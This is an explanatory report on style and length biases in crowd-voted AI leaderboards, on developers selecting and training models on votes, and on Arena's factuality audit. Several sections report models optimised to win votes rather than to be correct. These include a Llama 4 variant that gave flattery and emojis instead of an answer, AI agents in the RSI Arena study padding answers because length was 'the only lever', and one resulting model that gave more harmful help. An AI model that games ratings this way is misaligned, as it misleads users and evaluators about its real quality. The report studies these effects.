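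Caoui's analysis of Arena votes also used standardised counts instead of proportions. In its simplest fit, the coefficients were 0.086 for length and 0.091 for bold, which correspond to increases of about 9% and 10% in the odds of winning. These figures are close to those from Compar:IA, even though the votes come from Arena and partly from the same summer as LMSYS's analysis. This suggests that the choice of scale explains much of the apparent difference between the two arenas, though the comparison is not exact because Caoui's regression also includes other features and a later period.

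Estimates for emojis also depend on how they are measured. Chen and colleagues found almost no effect for the number of emojis, but Caoui, who recorded only whether an answer contained any, estimated a coefficient between 0.09 and 0.16. Compar:IA's figure for the number of emojis is also slightly positive. The effect is probably small, and its sign may depend on how many emojis an answer has.

A single coefficient also doesn't show how much voters differ. When Caoui let tastes vary between users and prompts, the average coefficient on length rose to 0.694, with a standard deviation of 1.098 between users. If tastes are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about a quarter of users would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers to an average prompt. For bold, the average was 0.103 and the standard deviation 0.680, so about 44% would prefer less of it. Arena nevertheless subtracts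 the same amount for length from every vote, including those of people who like short answers. Caoui's draft is preliminary, and he notes that the length coefficient probably includes a preference for complete answers.

### First impressions and longer conversations

Bold text had a much weaker link with winning on Compar:IA when users sent more than one message. In Zilinskas and colleagues' analysis of formatting, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning after a single user message and 7.4% higher odds after two or more. When the regression included length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The link between vocabulary variety and winning hardly changed with the number of messages, at 16.2% and 13.7%.

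One possible explanation is that bold text helps people see the main points of an answer quickly, which matters most when they know nothing else about the model. In a longer conversation, they also see whether the model follows instructions and accepts corrections. However, only 11.3% of the battles had more than one user message, and users chose whether to continue. Those who ask follow-up questions may be more patient or have a different kind of task, so the difference does not prove that conversation makes people less sensitive to bold. The difference persisted when Zilinskas and colleagues let the effect of formatting vary by topic.

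The figure for bold varied widely by topic. It was 63.7% for politics and government but 15.0% for education, although the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. Bold was clearly linked with winning in explanations, summaries and advice, while the estimate for translations was negative and too uncertain to interpret. Code blocks helped in coding tasks but had a negative estimate in writing tasks, which explains why their overall effect was close to zero.

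Zilinskas and colleagues also divided the models into three groups by their ordinary ratings. The figure for bold was 20.3% in the lowest group, 12.2% in the middle and 13.5% in the highest. The figure for lists fell from 13.8% in the lowest group to −5.4% in the highest, while the figure for headers followed no steady pattern. Formatting influences votes, and votes determined the groups, so we can't tell from these figures how the effect of formatting changes with a model's real ability.

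### Do adjusted rankings measure capability better?

If formatting merely distracts voters, removing its influence should make a ranking better reflect what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing three versions of the Compar:IA ranking with seven benchmarks that do not use arena votes. The first version was unadjusted, the second was adjusted for formatting, and the third was adjusted for formatting, length and language. They measured agreement with rank correlations, where 1 means two lists have the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

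The broadest benchmark was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and had 38 models in common with Compar:IA. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. With GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlations for 32 models were 0.753, 0.741 and 0.664, in the same order.

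The ranking adjusted for formatting had a lower correlation with all seven benchmarks than the unadjusted ranking did. This is weaker evidence against the adjustment than seven independent tests would be, because the benchmarks share many of the same models. Some also had only ten to thirteen models to compare. The uncertainty interval for the change in correlation included zero for every benchmark. For the Epoch index, it ran from −0.079 to +0.054, which is consistent with either a small improvement or a small deterioration.

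Most of the models with the largest rank changes are also missing from the comparison. On Compar:IA's live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more plausible, but neither model was among the 38 with an Epoch score. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat the new order as a sign that the adjustment gives believable results, not as independent confirmation.

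So the test does not show that adjustment makes a ranking worse, but it also does not support the claim that an adjusted rating is a purer measure of ability. On Compar:IA, a model's average use of formatting correlated at 0.60 with its unadjusted rating. As with length, adjusting for formatting may therefore remove real quality along with any undeserved advantage. The benchmarks can't separate the two, because they use their own questions and do not test the answers that won votes on Compar:IA.

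Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. A large difference between a model's two positions shows that its standing depends on presentation, without implying that either position is correct. Adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation between their rankings and Arena's in all four comparisons, but these differences were also too small to be conclusive.

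### Changing the form and keeping the content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), a study of AI models that evaluate answers, included a very small test that varied only formatting. Two people and five AI judges compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and the other in plain prose. The people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

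Soumik concludes that the four judges are biased towards Markdown beyond any real advantage in readability. The judges clearly favoured Markdown more than the two people did, but the human result comes from 60 judgements. Even if all of them were independent, the uncertainty would range from about 44% to 70%, which includes both no preference and a stronger effect than any arena has reported for bold.

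*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), describes a larger experiment. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering to the user or heavier in jargon, or to arrange them as lists. The model then rewrote each changed answer to remove the added feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these decisions with those of AI judges and of reward models, which score answers during the training of other models.

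Across all five features, people tended slightly to reject the version with more of the feature (an average correlation of −0.12), whereas a strong reward model tended to prefer it (+0.36). The average for people doesn't show that they dislike formatting, because it includes jargon and vagueness. People and reward models largely agreed on lists. The models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15%. If both figures refer to the same models, the human majority must have preferred the list in roughly 75% of pairs or more.

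This experiment is the best evidence here that formatting itself can win votes. It also suggests a stronger preference for lists than the small list coefficients in the arena data do. The two results are compatible because Bharadwaj and colleagues compared a list with ordinary prose, while in an arena both answers often contain lists and differ only in how many. The experiment used short English questions from Arena, for which a list is often a sensible answer.

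Length is harder to isolate because adding words to an answer nearly always adds information, repeats something or makes the writing worse. In one of the researchers' examples, a sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version is clumsier, but it also mentions jogging, cycling, resistance training and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A reader's choice between the two may reflect the extra advice or the clumsy prose rather than the length.

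In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) asked evaluators to judge answers with deliberate flaws. Evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. The lower ratings for short answers may partly reflect missing information that the user needed, rather than length alone.

A site can test the effect of formatting in a clean experiment because it can remove bold text and headers from an answer without changing the words. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling on arenas to add or remove formatting at random and see whether the votes change. They predict that if formatting affects votes by helping people find the main points, the effect should be larger after a single message than in a longer conversation.

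## What happens when developers select or train models on votes?

Developers can pass voters' biases on to their models in two ways. They can test several versions of a model on Arena and publish the one with the highest rating, which will often be one whose habits voters happen to like. They can also train a model on past votes, which teaches it those habits directly. Testing before release is common, and Arena had counted more than 300 such tests by April 2025.

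### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose a developer makes ten variants of a model, and Arena would rate all ten at 1,400 if it could collect unlimited votes. Each variant actually gets 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the public list. Against evenly matched opponents, the share of votes a variant wins varies by chance, like the share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Near an even score, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the measured ratings have a standard deviation of about 11 points.

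The ten ratings will average about 1,400, but the developer publishes only the highest. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 17 points. The developer can therefore expect to publish a rating of about 1,417 for a model that is no better than the other nine. The expected gain grows slowly as the number of variants rises:

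| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |
| 50 | 25 points |

New votes shrink this gain, because the published variant's luck in the first votes doesn't carry over to later ones. If the variant collects another 3,000 votes and the first 1,000 remain in the calculation, the gain falls from 17 points to about 4.

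In practice, some variants are better than others at winning votes, so part of the gain from choosing the top scorer lasts. Suppose that the ten variants' true ratings also have a standard deviation of 11 points. The best measured rating will be about 24 points above the average, and on average half of that lead will be real. But the real part may come from greater accuracy or just from longer answers. In LMSYS's 2024 analysis, one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 points, so length differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation would be enough to spread the variants' unadjusted ratings this widely. Style control would remove an advantage that came from length, but not one that came from flattery.

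### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. A different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", took second place on Arena, according to Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers. In an example from Surge AI, a user asked this version what time it was. It replied with bold text, emojis and paragraphs of flattery, and never answered the question. As described earlier, this version also fell in the ranking when Chen and colleagues adjusted for style and tone.

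Arena responded on 8 April in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison (2025)). Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers. It also added the downloadable version to the site to be rated separately, and promised to change its rules.

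Under Arena's current rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a public rating shortly before a model's release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one rated. If the two differ, Arena removes the rating until it has evaluated the public version.

The rule prevents a developer from earning a rating with one model and releasing another, but the developer can still customise a model for voters and release it to everyone.

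### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large developers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its competitors. Their co-authors come from several universities and the Allen Institute for AI. The study covers 243 models and about two million battles.

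To find unreleased models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking of models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew they could test several variants at once.

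LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also says that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old one was unclear. LMArena also reported evaluating nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues submitted at least some of the Cohere models for their own experiments.

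The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains by choosing among variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported two results, a gain of about 100 points with ten variants and one of about 50 points with 20. Both can't be right for the same simulation, because the expected gain rises with the number of variants. LMArena objected that their plot used random numbers drawn with an arbitrary spread, and that the size of the gain depended entirely on that spread. LMArena put the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

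The coin-toss calculation above gives about 14 points for the same case, and slightly less if some votes are ties, so Arena's figure is a much more plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone than 50 or 100 points. But Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical submissions, so it does not show how much a developer gains when its variants differ.

Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the live site. They submitted the same version of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both scored highly in Cohere's internal tests. These received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

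LMArena pointed out that the uncertainty intervals of the two identical submissions overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who could publish only one of the two ratings would still choose the higher one, 1,069. The 38-point gap between the different versions may be partly real. LMArena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best model. But "better" here means better at winning votes, and the rating doesn't show what the winning version did differently.

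Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address the selective publication of scores. He asked for a note beside each leading model with the number of variants its developer had tested and the scores of the others. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

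Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its April 2026 policy, a developer can still test several unreleased variants under anonymous names, see the results privately and withdraw variants. However, Arena now marks the rating of any model tested this way as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the release. The new votes correct for a variant that scored well by luck, but a variant that is better at pleasing voters will keep its advantage.

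### Who gets the data?

Private tests also give developers data. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer that runs its own model for Arena can see every prompt Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on another company's servers often have to use public data or ask Arena for 20% of their models' conversations. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

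The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which the paper calls fully open-source because their developers also release more of what went into them, received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the paper had left out models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the paper's two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

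Some of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, exceeded 3.3%. Arena said that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its reweighting of votes protects the ratings from uneven pairings but can't equalize the amount of data that developers collect. Under the current policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with exceptions for new and leading models. An earlier version gave higher-rated models a greater chance of appearing.

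Arena has been open about developers learning from its data. A March 2024 policy offered developers early access to battles involving their models, with the opponent's name removed where necessary (LMSYS, 2024). In its current policy, Arena says it shares conversations from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models".

### Learning from votes

Developers commonly train on votes by first building a reward model, a program that scores each answer. They adjust it until its scores predict the votes in a large set of past battles. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into predictions, treating each score as the strength of an answer rather than of a model. The developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the winning answer relative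 to the losing one. With either method, the language model learns what winning answers have in common, so if they tend to be longer, it may learn to write at length even where the extra text does not help.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of such data by training a language model on example conversations, varying the share that came from Arena while keeping the amount of training fixed. They tested the model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena prompts on which an AI judge compares models' answers. As Arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

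LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and no human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair, especially since AI judges can favour length and formatting more strongly than people do. Singh and colleagues still consider their estimate conservative, because large developers may have far more Arena data to train on.

Arena now uses a reward model of its own to predict ratings. Arena launched this service, AutoEval, in July 2026, and uses it to rate new models before enough people have voted on them. AutoEval works in four steps:

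1. It takes real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. It has the new model answer the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
4. It combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new model's rating.

To test the method, Arena trained the reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the ratings of models that came out later. The predicted order had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the order from human votes. When two models' ratings differed by more than ten points, AutoEval picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time.

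A correlation this high shows that past votes predict future ones, but a reward model that imitated every bias in the votes would also do well on this test, so the result doesn't establish that either set of votes is right. Arena says that AutoEval produces a ranking in under an hour and could help shortlist promising models from a large pool. Developers who use it this way could choose among far more variants than human voters could compare, but they would risk choosing variants that score well because of the reward model's own mistakes. Human votes should later expose these mistakes.

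### Ten AI agents and a few thousand votes

Developers rarely publish how they use votes to select or train models. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) carried out this process openly, with ten AI agents as the developers. Each agent was a language model that could run commands and carry out a long task by itself. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Each agent began with the same NVIDIA language model, which could continue a text but had not been trained to act as an assistant. The agents had six days, 1,000 hours of graphics processor time and $300 to spend on calls to AI models. They chose their own training data and methods. Their instructions said that people would judge the results but did not mention length, formatting or safety.

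Huang and colleagues then ran their own arena for four days, online and at a conference in San Francisco. They discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed this and other checks. In the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths, the longer answer won 72% of the time. It won 57% of the time when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

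In the second stage, each agent received its own model's battles, between 213 and 276 of them, along with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. Huang and colleagues did not tell the agents what patterns the votes contained. The improved models then competed in a new arena, where 1,319 of the 1,444 votes passed the checks. Both arenas also included NVIDIA's finished version of the model as a fixed point of comparison.

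Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained improved most, from 207 points behind to 35 behind. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508.

The gain of 172 points can't simply be the measured effect of longer answers, because these ratings already adjust for length. Without style control, the model went from 386 points behind to 81 behind, a gain of 305, so the adjustment removed 133 points, or a little under half of the gain. The remaining gain may reflect real improvement, since many of the model's earlier answers were too short to be useful. In the first arena, 21% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters.

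But the adjustment was uncertain. Huang and colleagues estimated it separately for each stage. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first stage, with an uncertainty interval that included zero, and 0.39 in the second. If the first-stage adjustment was too small, it would have made the model's initial deficit, and so its improvement, look larger than it was.

Some agents deliberately made their models write more. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer responses. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and versions of its model. By the agent's own measurement, this reward model predicted votes about as well as length alone did. Models could also improve without writing longer answers. The model that Step 5 Preview trained gained 98 points although its median length hardly changed, from 326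 tokens to 322. GPT-6 Astra's model cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's version.

Huang and colleagues also compared each model's change in rating with its change in results on 12 benchmarks of skills such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. They measured benchmark progress as a percentage of the gap between the unfinished model and NVIDIA's version. The two changes were unrelated, with a rank correlation (ρ) of −0.19. The model that gained 172 rating points advanced only four percentage points on the benchmarks. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 percentage points on the benchmarks, largely because it stopped formatting its answers as the scoring programs required. It also gave far more help with harmful requests than before.

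With only ten models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.65 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the result can't rule out a moderate link between the two kinds of improvement. It also can't show that the votes caused the changes, because the agents had extra time and computing power as well as votes, and no group had the extra time without the votes. Each agent ran only once. After Huang and colleagues removed battles in which the models searched the web, the ratings were based on just 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second.

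The models that voters judged were also weak. The underlying NVIDIA model has about 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them at a time. Several of the finished models gave fragments or ran out of space before reaching an answer. When a model's typical answer is 61 tokens long, a longer answer is often better, but a frontier model that already writes complete answers may only add padding by writing more.

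### Arena's customers

Arena earns its money from the companies it ranks. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that uses its community's votes to show developers and other businesses where their models are strong or weak. The service's annualized revenue had reached $30 million by December, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). By late June 2026, it was $100 million. Customers pay for the evaluations they use, so this figure is a projection from recent sales, not guaranteed income.

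LMArena promised at the launch to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Neither The Next Web nor Arena's critics present evidence that a payment has changed a public rating. Arena does have a less direct conflict of interest, because it earns more when developers test more, so it has a financial reason not to restrict the repeated private testing that Singh and colleagues criticised. Its customers also pay to learn what its voters like, which could help them raise their public ratings.

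### Should models learn what voters like?

Surge AI describes Arena votes as two-second judgements. It says the fastest way for developers to climb the ranking is to pad answers, format them heavily, add emojis and flatter the user. It argues that large companies have the resources to optimise for such votes, and that researchers made to pursue them neglect the harder work of making models more capable. In one battle it cites, a user wanted to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a confident plan with a table of projected growth, while the losing answer explained that the goal was impossible.

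Surge AI published this criticism to launch Antidote, its own ranking, in which paid experts judge the answers. The Next Web reports that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, sees Surge and similar companies as competing with Arena "for the same dollar". Surge AI also chose its examples to make a point, so they don't show how often such answers win. Haste can't fully explain why long answers win, because they also won most of the votes in *RSI Arena*, where every counted voter had time to read both answers.

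Critics with less of a commercial interest have made similar complaints. Surge AI quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that some teams' focus on Arena had produced "better LM Arena models" instead of better models overall. Willison thought it suspicious that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used most, ranked only 20th in April 2025.

Arena sees learning from votes as a benefit. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Arena as calling it "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit millions of people. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos compares voting on Arena to taking part in a democracy and tells users that their votes guide AI towards their values. This argument is strongest when the user is the best judge, as with the tone of a letter or the layout of a recipe, and weaker when the user can't check the answer.

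Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, defends part of Arena's position. He distinguishes training on the test set, where a model learns the answers to the actual test questions, from training on the test task, where it practises the kind of work the test involves. Training on the test set is cheating, but Arena's constant supply of new prompts makes it difficult. Training on the test task can be a legitimate way to improve a model.

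He argues that the competition is unfair because some developers have much more practice material than others, so he proposes that Arena release all its data. Limits on future collection would leave companies with the data they already have, whereas a full release would give every developer the same Arena data. A full release would make the competition fairer, but it would also let every developer train on the same voters' mistakes.

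## How well do crowd votes track correctness?

People who check the answers carefully agree with Arena's voters in about 70 to 80% of battles, but two people picking at random would agree half the time, and more often if both usually favoured the same model. A much larger check by Arena in July 2026 found only a weak link between how much people like a model and how often its claims are true.

### Arena's first comparison with experts

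Chiang and colleagues had graduate students, whom they call experts, fact-check votes by re-judging 160 randomly chosen battles. In each battle, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models, faced either Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, or OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. All three models are now long outdated. The students didn't know which model had written which answer.

The experts agreed with the original voters in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles. They agreed with each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer.

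However, GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles whoever judged them, which makes agreement easy. Against Llama, voters gave it 81.2% of the wins and the first expert gave it 89.4%. Suppose that the voters and this expert had decided independently of each other, at those rates. Both would have chosen GPT-4 Turbo in 0.812 × 0.894, or 72.6% of battles, and both would have chosen Llama in 0.188 × 0.106, or 2.0%. They would have agreed 74.6% of the time by chance, slightly more often than they actually did. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these figures:

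| Who agreed | Against Llama 2 13B | Expected by chance | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

The calculation assumes that nobody declared a tie. Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, and if ties were a third possible verdict, chance agreement would be lower and the voters' agreement would exceed it by more. The sample is also small, so each percentage could be off by roughly five to ten points. Even so, much of the agreement seems to come from GPT-4 Turbo usually being the better model, so we can't tell much from it about whether voters noticed the battles in which GPT-4 Turbo was wrong.

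GPT-4 Turbo's lead also grew when experts checked the claims. Its win rate against Llama corresponds to a lead of about 250 rating points among voters and, on average, about 350 among experts. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lead was about 200 points among voters and about 315 among experts. The voters ranked the models in the right order but underestimated the gaps between them.

Careless voting would pull every win rate towards 50%, because a random vote is as likely to help one model as the other. This would make models look more alike without changing their order. Mistakes that consistently favour one model's habits can change the order, and they are harder to detect in a comparison between very unequal models.

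### Smaller checks since then

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) studied votes on models that search the web. Three experts judged 100 of the battles again and, excluding ties, agreed with the users in 68% of cases. Miroyan and colleagues don't regard the user's choice as objectively correct, but they point out that only the user knows what they wanted from the prompt. Some of the disagreement may therefore be the experts' mistake.

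Miroyan and colleagues also examined whether voters reward good sourcing. For about 800 conversations, an AI system split the answers into claims and compared each claim with the web page that the model cited for it. The researchers then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and the AI system may have misread some pages, but the simplest explanation is that few voters open the links.

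People do seem to mark down answers for sourcing errors they can see without opening the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed people's choices between answers to research questions. Answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list had a win rate about 10 percentage points lower. These judges also preferred fewer citations, as long as the sources were varied, whereas Search Arena's voters preferred more. The judges and questions also differed from Search Arena's, so the visibility of the errors may not be the whole explanation.

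Votes and correctness scores still sometimes disagree when voters have the evidence at hand. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of answers with the relevant source text in front of them. They called 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times (72%, with an uncertainty interval from 59% to 82%). An AI judge gave the correctness scores, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the judge's errors.

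Many conversations contain few facts to get wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found that most were about recommendations, feelings or opinions. Only 12 answers contained factual claims, but nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user chose the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. That user could catch the error because they already knew the subject, which people asking questions usually don't.

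### How Arena checks claims

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with a check of the models' claims. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if it is true according to verifiable information from credible online sources.

The audit starts with a random sample of battles. Software splits each answer into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. In Arena's examples, the age of the US president is checkable, but whether the president is doing a good job is not. The software also skips sentences from fiction, such as one about a boy in Kansas fascinated by UFOs.

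AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. These estimates can be systematically too confident or too cautious, so Arena calibrates them against a set of verified claims. If the calibration works, about 80 of every 100 claims given an 80% probability will be true.

Next, the software averages the probabilities for each answer and turns the difference into a result for the battle. Arena describes the curve as a sigmoid, which in its usual form is

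result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B) / T))

where p_A and p_B are the two averages. The result is a fraction. A value of 0.5 is a tie, and a value close to 1 is a clear win for A. The constant T, called the temperature, determines how large a difference has to be to count as a clear win. Arena chose it so that these results vary as much as human votes do, but does not give its value.

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. Model A gives the year and the name of the company that dug the canal. The agents rate these two claims at 0.96 and 0.94, which average 0.95. Model B writes a short history with six claims, rated at 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.40, which average 0.85. The difference is 0.10, and if T were also 0.10, A's result would be 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and B's would be 0.27. The user enjoys the history and votes for B.

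Arena then fits a single set of ratings to both kinds of results, choosing the ratings with the smallest total penalty:

total penalty = (1 − w) × penalty for votes + w × penalty for factuality + a small penalty for extreme ratings

Each of the first two penalties works like the Bradley–Terry penalty for ordinary votes. The weight w sets how much the ranking depends on the audit rather than on votes, from 0% (votes only) to 100% (audit only). The default is 25%.

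The effect is easiest to see with just two models. Suppose that A wins 45% of the votes against B, but averages 0.73 in the audit. If each penalty is an average over its own battles, the fitted chance that A wins is the weighted average of the two figures:

0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.52

A goes from 35 points behind B to about 14 points ahead. Giving factuality a quarter of the weight can therefore reverse a close result, but overcoming a big lead in votes would take a much larger difference in factuality.

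When only one answer in a battle makes checkable claims, Arena scores the battle as a factual tie if those claims are true "in aggregate" and as a loss for that answer if they are false in aggregate. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the user's vote counts.

### What the audit found

Arena's agents checked more than 2 million claims. More than 1.3 million came from about 130,000 battles in the text ranking, and more than 700,000 from about 40,000 battles in the search ranking. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. Text answers averaged five claims, and search answers nearly ten.

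The agents judged 87% of the claims in text battles and 89% of those in search battles to be true. If errors were spread evenly and independently, about half of text answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50), as would about 69% of search answers with ten claims. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the actual shares are likely to be lower.

Accuracy varied only slightly between subjects. Models did best on mathematical tasks, reasonably well in software, medicine and science, and worst on legal and government topics.

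Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between the preference score and the factuality score, and calls the two signals "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the models at the top of the ordinary ranking lose points as factuality gains weight. The pattern differs between developers:

| Developer | As factuality gains weight | Factuality over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scores rise or stay level | Steady improvement |
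| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Scores rise or stay level | Much worse with Grok 4.1, better since |
| Anthropic | Scores fall or stay level | Little change over the past year |
| Google | Scores fall or stay level | Little change over the past year, with Gemini 2.5 still the most factual series |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 falls heavily | Large improvement on the first Muse Spark, but still behind |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.1 falls heavily | Not reported |

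Preference scores have risen over time for nearly all of these developers, but only OpenAI's factuality has risen steadily with them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was Anthropic's most factual Opus model until Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 is more factual than Grok 4.1 but far less popular with voters. Most open models also lose points, but Mistral Medium 3.5 and a preview of Tencent's Hy3 do not.

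The correlation between models can be weak even if every voter prefers a true claim to a false one. A model that refuses to answer loses votes without making false claims, and one that gives long, informative answers may win votes while making more mistakes. Both weaken the correlation, and errors by the checkers would weaken it further.

A more direct measure would be how often users voted for the answer with the larger share of true claims. Arena has this information for each audited battle but doesn't include the figure in its findings. The top models' fall is also expected when two measures are only weakly related, because the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other, so the fall does not by itself show that the most capable models make more errors than weaker ones.

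### True claims and correct answers

The audit measures the share of an answer's claims that are true, which is not the same as whether the answer is correct. In the Suez example, B made about five true claims and A made about two, yet A won because B also made a doubtful one. A plain average counts every claim equally, so A would win whether the doubtful claim concerned the opening date or a minor detail about the opening ceremony. A would deserve to win in the first case, but many readers would reasonably prefer B in the second.

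Arena acknowledges that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful. It says that people would prefer a nearly empty answer that is 100% true to a very informative one that is 90% true only when the stakes are extremely high. It chose the 25% weight as a balance, heavy enough to keep careless models from the top. The choice is a judgement about what a ranking should reward, and a different weight would produce a different order.

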